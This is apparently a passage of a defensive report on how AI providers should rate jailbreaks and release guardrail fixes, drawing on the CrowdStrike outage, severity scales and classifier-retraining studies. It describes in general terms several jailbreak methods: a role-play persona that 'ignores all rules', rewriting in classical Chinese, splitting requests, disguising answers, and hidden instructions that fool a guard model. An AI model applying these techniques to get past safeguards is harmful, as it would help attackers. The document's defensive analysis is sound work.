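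That is a serious penalty for a security company, but outsiders can't easily tell how strictly Microsoft applies it. Microsoft's announcement of the rules doesn't mention a minimum waiting time or an independent auditor. Its public membership criteria, in a version from 2024, require a yearly certificate from an independent laboratory, but the laboratories test protection against malware, not how a vendor releases updates. Members also sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a comment published with the announcement in June 2025, CrowdStrike said it met all the new standards. Microsoft also sells a competing product, so it has a reason to be strict with its rivals, and they have a reason to distrust it.

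CrowdStrike needs Windows, so Microsoft can set conditions on how it releases updates. A company that runs its own model on its own servers can change its guardrail classifier without anyone else's permission. Customers who want staged releases will have to ask for them in their contracts or persuade a government to require them.

### Moving antivirus products out of the kernel

In 2025 Microsoft also began giving selected vendors a new platform on which security products can run in user mode, like ordinary applications, so that a fault need not crash Windows. In November 2026, Maldonado's *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* reported that Microsoft was opening this platform and that there were dates for Defender, ESET's product and CrowdStrike's Falcon. Geller describes the redesign as difficult and notes that Microsoft and its partners have said little about it publicly.

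Not all vendors have welcomed the change. The Slovak company ESET said in 2024 that it was "imperative" for security products to keep the option of kernel access, and that no change should weaken security. CrowdStrike argued a year later that attackers work in the kernel and that defenders must be able to work there too. Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping their access, but Microsoft's own explanation of why vendors use kernel drivers supports much of their argument. CrowdStrike has promised to adopt the new platform's features where they protect customers as well as a kernel driver does.

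Running the security software in user mode would have made the July crash much less serious. It would not have prevented many of the earlier failures, in which the product worked as designed but acted on the wrong target. A program outside the kernel can still delete shortcuts or quarantine a file that Windows needs, if it has permission. For guardrails, wrong verdicts like these matter more than crashes.

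Microsoft has also added quick machine recovery, which can deliver a repair to a computer that cannot start Windows. This could have spared administrators many visits to individual machines in 2024. When Microsoft announced the feature, it was on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11, but administrators had to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions. Large organisations, which suffered most in 2024, use those two editions.

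### Do the new rules work?

Releasing the file in stages would probably have contained the July crash. Machines crashed soon after receiving the file, the crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike took only 78 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw the file, even without a test group. A test group that received the file an hour or two earlier would have given enough warning.

There is much less evidence that the new practices have prevented later failures. CrowdStrike's anniversary account lists new tools but doesn't identify any update that the rings stopped or give failure rates from before and after the change. The absence of another crash on this scale proves little by itself, because such crashes were rare under the old process too. If the old process would have caused one every ten years on average, the chance of getting from July 2024 to November 2026 without another would have been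 about 79% even with no changes.

A better measure would be the number of updates a vendor halted at the canary stage, along with how many machines each had reached and the damage it would have done to the rest. CrowdStrike must have at least some of this information, since its system determines after each ring whether to continue the rollout. Publishing it would be slightly embarrassing, but it would also provide the first direct evidence that the rings stop faulty updates from spreading.

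### The cost of waiting

Staging updates leaves the last customers to receive them exposed to attack for longer. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that among exploited software flaws with published example attack code, attackers struck 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest attack came after 35 minutes. These figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so they overstate the danger of a typical flaw. Still, a customer who delays all detection content by two days will sometimes receive it after the attack.

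CrowdStrike's new controls raise the same concern. They let customers choose to receive updates at once or later, but heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that a delay carries its own risks. CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn against staying on old versions for similar reasons. They would rather vendors improve their release process than customers slow it down, and they accept that an urgent security fix may need a faster rollout than routine content.

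A successful attack can also be far worse than a crash. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a 2025 article on what the incident means for health care, reports that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. That is over a hundred times the median downtime the San Diego team measured in the CrowdStrike outage.

Some invented numbers show how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a vendor protects ten million machines and that one update in 10,000 crashes every machine it reaches. At three updates a day, that is about one disaster every nine years. Without staging, the average update then causes 1,000 crashes. A canary of 1% that always catches the fault reduces this to 10, which saves 990. Now suppose that the attack in question would break into ten more machines for every hour that the remaining customers wait:

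| Wait after the canary | Crashes avoided on average | Extra machines attacked | Crashes avoided per extra machine attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 990 | 5 | 198 |
| 24 hours | 990 | 240 | about 4 |

If a successful attack is a hundred times as bad as a crash, it is worth waiting half an hour but not a full day. For an attack that spreads a hundred times more slowly, even a full day is worth waiting. The factor of a hundred is only a rough guide, because the hospital figures compare whole organisations rather than single machines. But a short canary would usually be worth having even if the numbers were quite different, because most of the benefit comes from the first few minutes of watching.

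This works for crashes because they are obvious. A half-hour canary would be much less likely to catch a fault like the one in Microsoft Defender in 2023, when people discovered that shortcuts were missing when they needed them. A guardrail that has become slightly too strict is even harder to spot in half an hour.

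## Deciding how fast a guardrail fix must go out

When someone reports a jailbreak, the provider has to decide how much to test a fix and how long to wait before releasing it to everyone. That depends on how much harm the jailbreak can do in the meantime and how much harm a faulty fix would do. Since June 2026 several organisations have proposed ways to rate jailbreaks, but these ratings describe only the attack. A provider also has to estimate the risk of the fix, and a simple comparison of harms can combine the two.

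### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software vendors have had a common measure of severity for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. AI developers had no equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale applies only to jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

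A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- Breadth of capability gain is the range of targets and types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
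- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The example of CJS-4 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, and the example of CJS-0 is a database attack found in common tutorials.

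Total harm is the harm per attack multiplied by the number of attacks. If each extra point means "several times worse", adding points amounts to multiplying these underlying quantities. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which fits this reading. It is still hard to see how anyone could verify that a point of breadth matters as much as a point of discoverability. The one exception to adding points is when the capability gain is 0. The reviewer then stops and assigns CJS-0, so a well-known trick that adds no capability can't earn a high rating.

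Reviewers can raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another, or if a single output is dangerous in itself, such as the details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result, although the developer can still score the axes leniently.

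Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do. If a jailbreak had let a model find this flaw in December 2021, when, by assumption, no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is rated only CJS-0.

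A rating can therefore go out of date, falling when other tools catch up and rising when someone posts a confidential technique online. Better attack methods can also make jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a way to refine attacks automatically using only a model's responses. Two months later, the institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes both events as part of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover.

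### A proposal for government reviewers

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, published its own four axes on 26 June 2026, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. The two sets overlap considerably:

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth of capability gain |
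| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by a software agent | Partly ease of weaponization |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that works for only one answer gives an attacker advice, but one that keeps working through a long task could let an agent carry out much of the attack. CJS partly covers this, because its score for ease of weaponization rises when the model does more of the work, but a reviewer could easily overlook it there. CNAS's universality axis also covers different fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while CJS covers only one.

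CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported attack, try variations and test it on other companies' models. Those tests would show whether the jailbreak offers anything new, which is the hardest part of Anthropic's scale to judge from a written report. The response would then depend on the severity, though CNAS doesn't turn its axes into a number. It could range from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to people with a verified identity or withdrawing the model from the public. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers were likely to target.

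### Adoption and criticism

The industry has continued to work on a common scale. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating. The rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. This suggests developers broadly agree on what to measure, but a proposal doesn't commit any of them to a deadline.

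Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more concerned about who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they support CJS and want other developers to join, in cybersecurity and other dangerous fields. But they object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have a reason to understate the severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and reports that developers dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

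Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals and that a company's leaders sign off whenever they overrule the expert. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each fix took. These figures would help show whether severe jailbreaks get faster fixes.

A rating also can't speed up a fix if nobody reads the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak with extremely dangerous results, and received only an automatic reply. Anthropic has promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock and, for the most severe jailbreaks, to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

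Experience with CVSS suggests that even an accurate severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing them at random. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days, and can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. CISA has since stopped basing the US government's repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision framework called SSVC.

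CJS has a similar gap, because none of its axes measures whether attackers are using the jailbreak. The provider of a hosted model can often find out, since every request passes through its servers. If it keeps enough of that traffic, it can search for the technique and count the accounts that have tried it. This gives it much better evidence than most software vendors have about attacks on their customers.

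Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. A provider with both kinds of customer may need to treat the same report as urgent for one and routine for the other. The newsletter suggests that an independent body own the scale and that it be merged with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws from the software security group OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in that outcome, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same concern about companies rating themselves.

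Measurements could replace some of the judgements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price in dollars is easier to compare than a score for discoverability, but it is only the price for one team with one set of methods. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

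### Weighing a delay against a bad update

Even a perfect severity scale would not be enough to decide how fast to release a fix, because it leaves out the risk that the fix is faulty. Two jailbreaks may both be rated CJS-3, but one may need only a single new text signature, while the other needs a retrained classifier that could start blocking ordinary programming questions. The provider should release the second fix more carefully.

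Suppose that a fix is ready, and the provider can either release it to all traffic at once or try it on a canary first. The values below are invented for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the fix is faulty | 0.02 |
| D | Damage per hour from a faulty fix at full release | 100 |
| T | Hours from full release to rollback | 2 |
| q | Chance that the canary reveals the fault | 0.9 |
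| f | Share of traffic in the canary | 0.01 |
| t | Length of the canary in hours | 0.5 |
| h | Expected harm per hour while the jailbreak still works | Varies |

D and h can be in any unit, such as dollars, but must use the same one. Releasing the fix to everyone at once causes expected damage of p × D × T, or 4 units. The canary prevents this damage when it reveals the fault, so it reduces the expected damage by p × q × D × T, or 3.6 units.

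The canary also has two costs. The jailbreak keeps working on the rest of the traffic while the provider waits, which costs (1 − f) × h × t. A faulty fix also harms the canary group, at an expected cost of p × f × D × t, only 0.01 units here. The canary is worthwhile when the saving exceeds these costs:

p × q × D × T > (1 − f) × h × t + p × f × D × t

With the example values, this becomes 3.6 > 0.495h + 0.01, so the canary prevents more harm than it causes unless h exceeds about 7.25, or about 7% of the hourly damage from a bad full release. If the jailbreak causes 1 unit of harm an hour, waiting allows about 0.5 units of harm and prevents 3.6. If it causes 100 units an hour, waiting allows nearly 50 units and still prevents only 3.6, so the provider should release the fix immediately. Anthropic's example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids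 or banks, would be in this range or far above it.

The hardest number to estimate is h, especially when nobody knows whether attackers have the technique. It is an average over the possibilities. If a jailbreak would cause 1,000 units of harm an hour in the hands of attackers, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have it, h is 1 and the canary is worth running. If the chance is 1 in 100, h is 10 and it isn't. Nobody can reliably tell which of these chances is right by reading a written report, which is another reason to search recent traffic before deciding.

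The canary is usually a small part of the total delay. A half-hour canary adds only 3% to Sangfor's best time of 16 hours. A provider that wants to close holes sooner has much more to gain from faster reporting and training than from skipping the canary. When the harm is catastrophic, the provider can't wait 16 hours for a classifier and needs a cruder measure that it can apply at once, such as restricting access to the model.

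### An older version of the same problem

System administrators had to make a similar choice long before AI providers did. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modelled when to install a security patch that might be faulty. The expected cost of installing the patch is the chance that it fails times the cost of recovery, plus the work of installing it. The expected cost of waiting is the chance of a break-in times the cost of cleaning up after it.

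Over time, other users discover which patches are bad and attackers learn to exploit the flaw, so installing becomes safer and waiting becomes more dangerous. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the expected cost of installing is no more than that of waiting. If installation takes almost no work and a break-in costs C times as much to repair as a bad patch, the administrator should install once the chance that the patch is bad is no more than C times the chance of a break-in.

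To estimate the chance of failure, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%. Half of the warnings about faulty patches came within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Three of the 19 replacement patches were faulty too. The team suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults slowed at those points. It had no good data on break-ins and left each administrator to estimate that risk, much as this report leaves h to the provider. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later developed a richer economic model for large organisations that includes the effects of patches on both data secrecy and system availability.

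The advice to wait doesn't apply to guardrails. An administrator who waits learns from everyone who installs the patch first, and Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it. A provider's guardrail doesn't run anywhere else, so the provider learns nothing by holding back a finished fix. To learn whether the fix works, it has to test it or run it on some traffic, in a canary or in shadow mode.

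The failure rate from 2002 also shows how sensitive the canary calculation is. Each row below changes one value in the example and keeps the rest:

| Change | The canary pays if h is below |
|---|---|
| None | 7.25 |
| One fix in 1,000 is faulty (p = 0.001) | 0.36 |
| 18% of fixes are faulty (p = 0.18) | 65 |
| The canary reveals only 30% of faults (q = 0.3) | 2.4 |
| Rollback takes 15 minutes (T = 0.25) | 0.9 |
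| Recovery takes two days (T = 48) | 175 |

One in 1,000 is roughly McAfee's rate of serious failures, mostly for routine updates. The 18% includes many patches with minor problems, for which D would be much lower than 100. The failure rate for an urgent guardrail fix is probably between the two. Rushing a fix makes it more likely to be faulty, so a canary of the same length is more worthwhile for an emergency fix than for a routine update, unless the harm from the jailbreak is also much greater.

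The last two rows show how much depends on the speed of recovery. When recovery is as slow as it was after the CrowdStrike crash, waiting half an hour is worthwhile even during a serious attack. The provider of a hosted guardrail can more often justify releasing a fix immediately, but only if it notices faults quickly. If a classifier is slightly too strict and nobody realises for two days, T is 48 for a guardrail too, although D will be smaller.

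### Levels of urgency

The same formula gives the longest canary worth running for a given harm. With the example values, this is about 30 hours when h is 0.1, three and a half hours when h is 1, 22 minutes when h is 10, and two minutes when h is 100. These are upper limits, and they assume that a canary of any length reveals 90% of faults. A two-minute canary would reveal little besides crashes, so the provider might as well release the fix to everyone when h is 100.

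The levels in the table are inferred from this calculation and its invented numbers, and no developer or standards body has adopted them. They are based on expected harm per hour rather than the CJS level, because a CJS-3 jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows about can wait longer than another CJS-3 jailbreak that attackers are already using. A provider should reassess the level whenever the technique leaks, new attempts appear in the traffic or another tool makes the jailbreak redundant.

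| Urgency | Harm per hour, compared with a bad full release | Typical case | Release speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Equal or greater | Attackers are using the jailbreak to cause severe harm that other tools could not | Restrict access at once if no fix is ready; release the fix to everyone after a brief check that it runs |
| High | About a tenth | The technique is public and gives skilled attackers a real advantage | Canary of up to 20 minutes, then everyone |
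| Moderate | About a hundredth | The gain is serious, but there is no sign that attackers have the technique | Canary of one to three hours, full release the same day |
| Low | A thousandth or less | The jailbreak offers little that other tools don't | Normal staged release over a day or more |

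## Choosing what to change

A guardrail fix can be as small as a rule that blocks one phrase or as drastic as switching off the model. The urgency of the jailbreak limits the choice. For most serious jailbreaks, the provider should block the reported technique with a narrow temporary rule and later replace that rule with a retrained classifier.

### Seven possible changes

The retraining times in this table come from providers. The other entries are estimates that assume the provider has already built the tools it needs.

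| Change | Time to build | Predictability | Attacks it stops | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text signature | Minutes to hours | High | Those that reuse the same wording or template | Delete the rule |
| Lower classifier threshold | Minutes | Fairly high | Those that score just below the old threshold | Restore the old number |
| Edited policy, for a guardrail that reads one | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Those that the new wording clearly describes | Restore the old text |
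| Retrained classifier | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, weeks for some changes | Low | The technique and many of its variants | Restore the previous version |
| Forced fallback to a weaker model | Minutes | High | Those that need the stronger model's abilities | Restore the old routing |
| Restricted access | Minutes if the provider has already verified some users, otherwise weeks | High | Those by people outside the approved group | Readmit everyone |
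| Suspension | Minutes | Complete | All | Restart the service |

A lower threshold helps only if the classifier already scores the attack somewhat higher than ordinary traffic. Suppose the guardrail blocks everything that scores above 0.9. If the reported jailbreak scores 0.87, lowering the threshold to 0.85 stops it while blocking little additional ordinary traffic. If it scores 0.2, the provider would have to block a large share of ordinary traffic to catch it. Scoring the reported attack takes seconds, so it is worth doing before changing the threshold.

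A forced fallback, which sends requests to a weaker model, works however attackers word the jailbreak, as long as the provider can recognise the topic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the weaker GPT-5.2. In an emergency, a provider with such a system could send every cybersecurity request to the weaker model. The fallback adds no protection if the weaker model can do the same harmful task, though in that case the jailbreak added little danger.

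While a broad guardrail is in place, many legitimate users get worse answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to a less capable model, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise classifier reduced this rerouting by about 85% in testing.

Restricting access is quick only if the provider already knows who its users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that pass verification. A provider that has already verified such users can keep a feature open to them while closing it to everyone else. Without verification, it may have to shut out everybody. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for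 all users because a government order had barred foreign nationals and it could not check in real time which users they were.

Some restrictions are milder. According to an OpenAI help page, some requests to GPT-5.6 about cybersecurity or biology go through additional checks, depending partly on the account's recent activity. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. During an emergency, a provider could apply such checks to more accounts without cutting anyone off.

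### Why signatures are predictable and retraining is not

A text signature changes the guardrail's verdict only on text that matches it. Suppose attackers share a jailbreak that asks the model to play "Professor Marlow", a chemist who ignores all rules. An engineer can write a signature for that name in minutes and search the past month's requests for it. If there are 40 matches, the engineer can read them all and check whether any came from a legitimate user, such as a novelist. But an attacker can evade the signature just by renaming the professor.

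Swanda and colleagues write their signatures in YARA, a tool originally made for identifying malware. A YARA signature can combine several patterns and require, for example, that two phrases appear together. They recommend YARA for attacks built on a fixed template. It would be much less useful against one attack Sangfor faced, which rewrites each request in classical Chinese and need not repeat any phrase.

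A classifier scores every request with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than with a separate entry for each attack. If it is trained on the Marlow prompts, it may learn a general pattern, such as a fictional expert used as an excuse for a dangerous question, and so also catch the renamed professor. The same adjustments may raise the scores of harmless role-play or lower the scores of an unrelated attack. Engineers can't list the affected requests in advance, as they can with a signature. They can only test a large sample and hope that it resembles real traffic.

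### The Rapid Response experiments

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a guardrail can learn from very few examples of a new attack. They tested six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful attack. Another language model then imitated that attack up to 1,000 times with different harmful goals, a step the team calls jailbreak proliferation.

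The team used this material in five ways:

- A language model wrote text patterns and revised them until they matched the attacks but not a set of harmless requests.
- The team trained the guard further on the attacks and on harmless requests.
- A simple classifier learned to separate attacks from harmless requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
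- The guard received the five most similar known attacks as examples each time it judged a request.
- A language model wrote reminders to add to users' requests, which were meant to make the protected model resist the attack.

Further training worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It also cut the success rate of variants the defender had not seen, such as the same strategy with a different code or fictional setting, more than 15-fold. Text patterns cut the success rate of the familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

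Most of the benefit of training came from the imitations. When the team trained the guard only on the original examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar attacks and variants. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The number of imitations mattered more than the capability of the model that wrote them.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Further training caused the smallest increase, but the experiment favoured it in two ways. After training, the team reset the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. The harmless training examples also came from WildChat, so the guard was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. The increase could be larger for other kinds of harmless requests.

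These experiments are good evidence that a few examples are enough to start with, but weaker evidence about real attackers, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody studied the new defence to find a way round it. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response suits cases where each failure does limited harm. A fix that arrives after the first successful attack is too late if one answer could help someone cause a disaster.

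### What newer studies found

Sangfor's experience supports the claim that retraining covers variants. Ming and colleagues trained the company's guardrail on their own examples of three jailbreak techniques, then tested it on attacks from published academic methods that had not been part of the training. The scores use the same 100-point measure as Sangfor's release rule:

| Technique | Score on the academic attack before training | After training |
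|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 77.3 | 92.4 |

The same results show side effects. When the team trained the guardrail to recognise misinformation about territorial disputes, its score on the mathematical attack fell from 78.2 to 70.8. After a later round on gambling, its score on a general moderation test fell from 77.8 to 73.8, while its score on a Chinese safety test rose from 89.2 to 92.4. Sangfor's release rule did not cover the general test or the mathematical attack, which was still new, so neither fall would have stopped a release. Some of this movement may be chance, because Sangfor trains each version from the same starting model instead of adjusting the last one, but a customer whose requests suddenly fail is affected either way.

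The retrained classifier for Fable 5 had a similar drawback. Anthropic reports that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Training only on the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about saves time, but it can make the guardrail less accurate. When Ming and colleagues tried this for gambling, the resulting guardrail caught 89.9% of harmful requests and blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. When they also included a selection of easy examples, it caught 98.9% and blocked 1.5%. The easy examples seem to keep the classifier from getting worse at what it already does well.

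Other researchers have tried to avoid retraining the whole classifier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a specialist classifier for each threat and a router that assigns each request to one of them. When a new threat appears, developers train one new specialist and update the router, leaving the old specialists unchanged. This should limit side effects, although a faulty router could still send ordinary requests to the wrong specialist. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the guardrail itself unchanged and turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance for it, which would suit a small provider that can't retrain often.

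Sometimes retraining cannot fix the problem because the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past Anthropic's older pair of classifiers by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. More training on disguised answers would have helped only to a limited extent. Switching to a classifier that reads the request and the answer together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but required 50% more computing.

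The team's final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses 3.5% as much computing as the older design. Much of the saving comes from its first stage, a very small classifier called a linear probe. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate small language model. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team doesn't report how quickly it can update the system.

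Probes also complicate an emergency change of model. A probe is trained on the activations of one model, so a provider that moves traffic to a weaker model needs a probe for that model too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies a related case, in which a provider updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. One check it considers needs no new labels. The provider runs its old labelled prompts through the new model and compares how well the probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones before and after the update.

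### Guardrails that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns roughly where to draw the line between allowed and prohibited content from thousands of examples labelled by people or other models, not from its provider's safety policy. Anthropic's classifiers also learn from examples, but language models generate those examples from a written document, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. Changing the constitution therefore has no effect until someone retrains the classifier. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the constitution, consult experts and retrain.

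OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, free to download, that receive the developer's policy with each text and reason about whether the text breaks it. The developer can change what the guardrail blocks by editing the policy. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can change policies there faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it doesn't give a time.

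In the Marlow case, an engineer could add an instruction telling the guardrail to judge a fictional expert's answer by what a reader could do with it. This would still apply if the professor's name were changed. Its effect is harder to predict than a signature's, because the model has to interpret the instruction for every request, and a vague instruction could block a lot of ordinary fiction.

Accuracy is a further concern. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of cases right on a test with several policies at once. A case counts as right only if the model judges the text correctly under every policy, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only about 47%. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands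 of good examples can do better.

Reading and reasoning also take time and computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To reduce this load, it uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology to select texts for the slower model to examine. A policy edit therefore can't stop a jailbreak that the small classifier misses, because the slower model never checks that text against the policy. A guard model that can follow instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. Peng and colleagues used this weakness to get one of their attacks past Llama Guard 2.

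An edited policy is a good temporary fix for an attack with no fixed wording, if the attack reaches the model that reads the policy. A trained classifier is usually the better choice for lasting protection against a serious threat.

### A temporary rule, then a new classifier

The differences between these fixes suggest an order of work for a jailbreak with recognisable wording:

1. Write the narrowest signature that catches the reported attack and check it against recent requests. Release it with an expiry date and the name of the person responsible for it.
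2. Start retraining the classifier at once. If the provider may keep the requests that the signature blocks, they can supply fresh examples.
3. Test and release the new classifier, and confirm that it catches the stored attacks without the signature's help.
4. Switch the signature from blocking to recording, then delete it if the attack does not return.

Some evidence supports each half of this plan. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, text patterns quickly reduced familiar attacks, and further training worked much better against variants. Sangfor has shown that a company can retrain a working guardrail within a day. Cisco already works in this order. Swanda and colleagues allow several days to weeks to release a new model, so the signature may have to block attacks for that long. None of these teams tested the whole sequence against attackers who kept changing their methods, so its advantage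 over retraining alone is still an inference.

A signature is useful even if attackers can sidestep it in minutes. It stops people who copy a prompt without understanding it, and it may force others to use clumsier methods. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who has to add a disguise may therefore get worse help. But the gap between the two results suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and a simple change of name doesn't reduce it at all. The signature gives the provider time to retrain, but the provider should not relax the retraining schedule because of it.

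Some attacks require changes to the plan. If the jailbreak has no recognisable wording, a policy edit or a small threshold change can replace the signature, again with an expiry date. If a single answer could be catastrophic, the provider should use a forced fallback or restrict access until the classifier is ready. If the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs, redesigning it may take much longer than retraining it, so the provider needs a temporary measure it can tolerate for that long.

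### Rules that nobody removes

Temporary rules often become permanent. Once the emergency is over, removing a rule brings no visible benefit, and whoever removes it will get the blame if the attack returns. *When protections outlive their purpose*, from the software hosting company GitHub, describes users who reported getting a "too many requests" error after opening only a few pages. Staff had added the rules that caused these errors during past attacks and then left them in place.

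The rules wrongly blocked only three or four requests per 100,000. GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media, and engineers had to trace the requests through several layers of equipment to find the rules responsible. A guardrail provider could easily miss an error of that size. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged about 50 requests per 100,000, so three or four more could look like ordinary variation.

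Small errors add up, though. Sangfor had to deal with 15 new threats in two months, or about 90 a year. Suppose a provider writes one signature for each threat, and each signature wrongly blocks one request in 100,000. If nobody removes any signatures, after a year they wrongly block 90 requests in 100,000, nearly twice the flag rate of that whole system. If each signature expires after two weeks, only three or four are active at a time.

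Antivirus vendors have let their signature sets grow for much longer. ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program maintained by Cisco's threat researchers. In November, ClamAV (2025) said that its signature set had grown "without bound" since 2002 and had become expensive to distribute and too large for some servers. The team retired signatures that had matched little or nothing in its data over a long period. When the change took effect in December, ClamAV reported that the combined size of its two main files had fallen from 225 MB to 107 MB.

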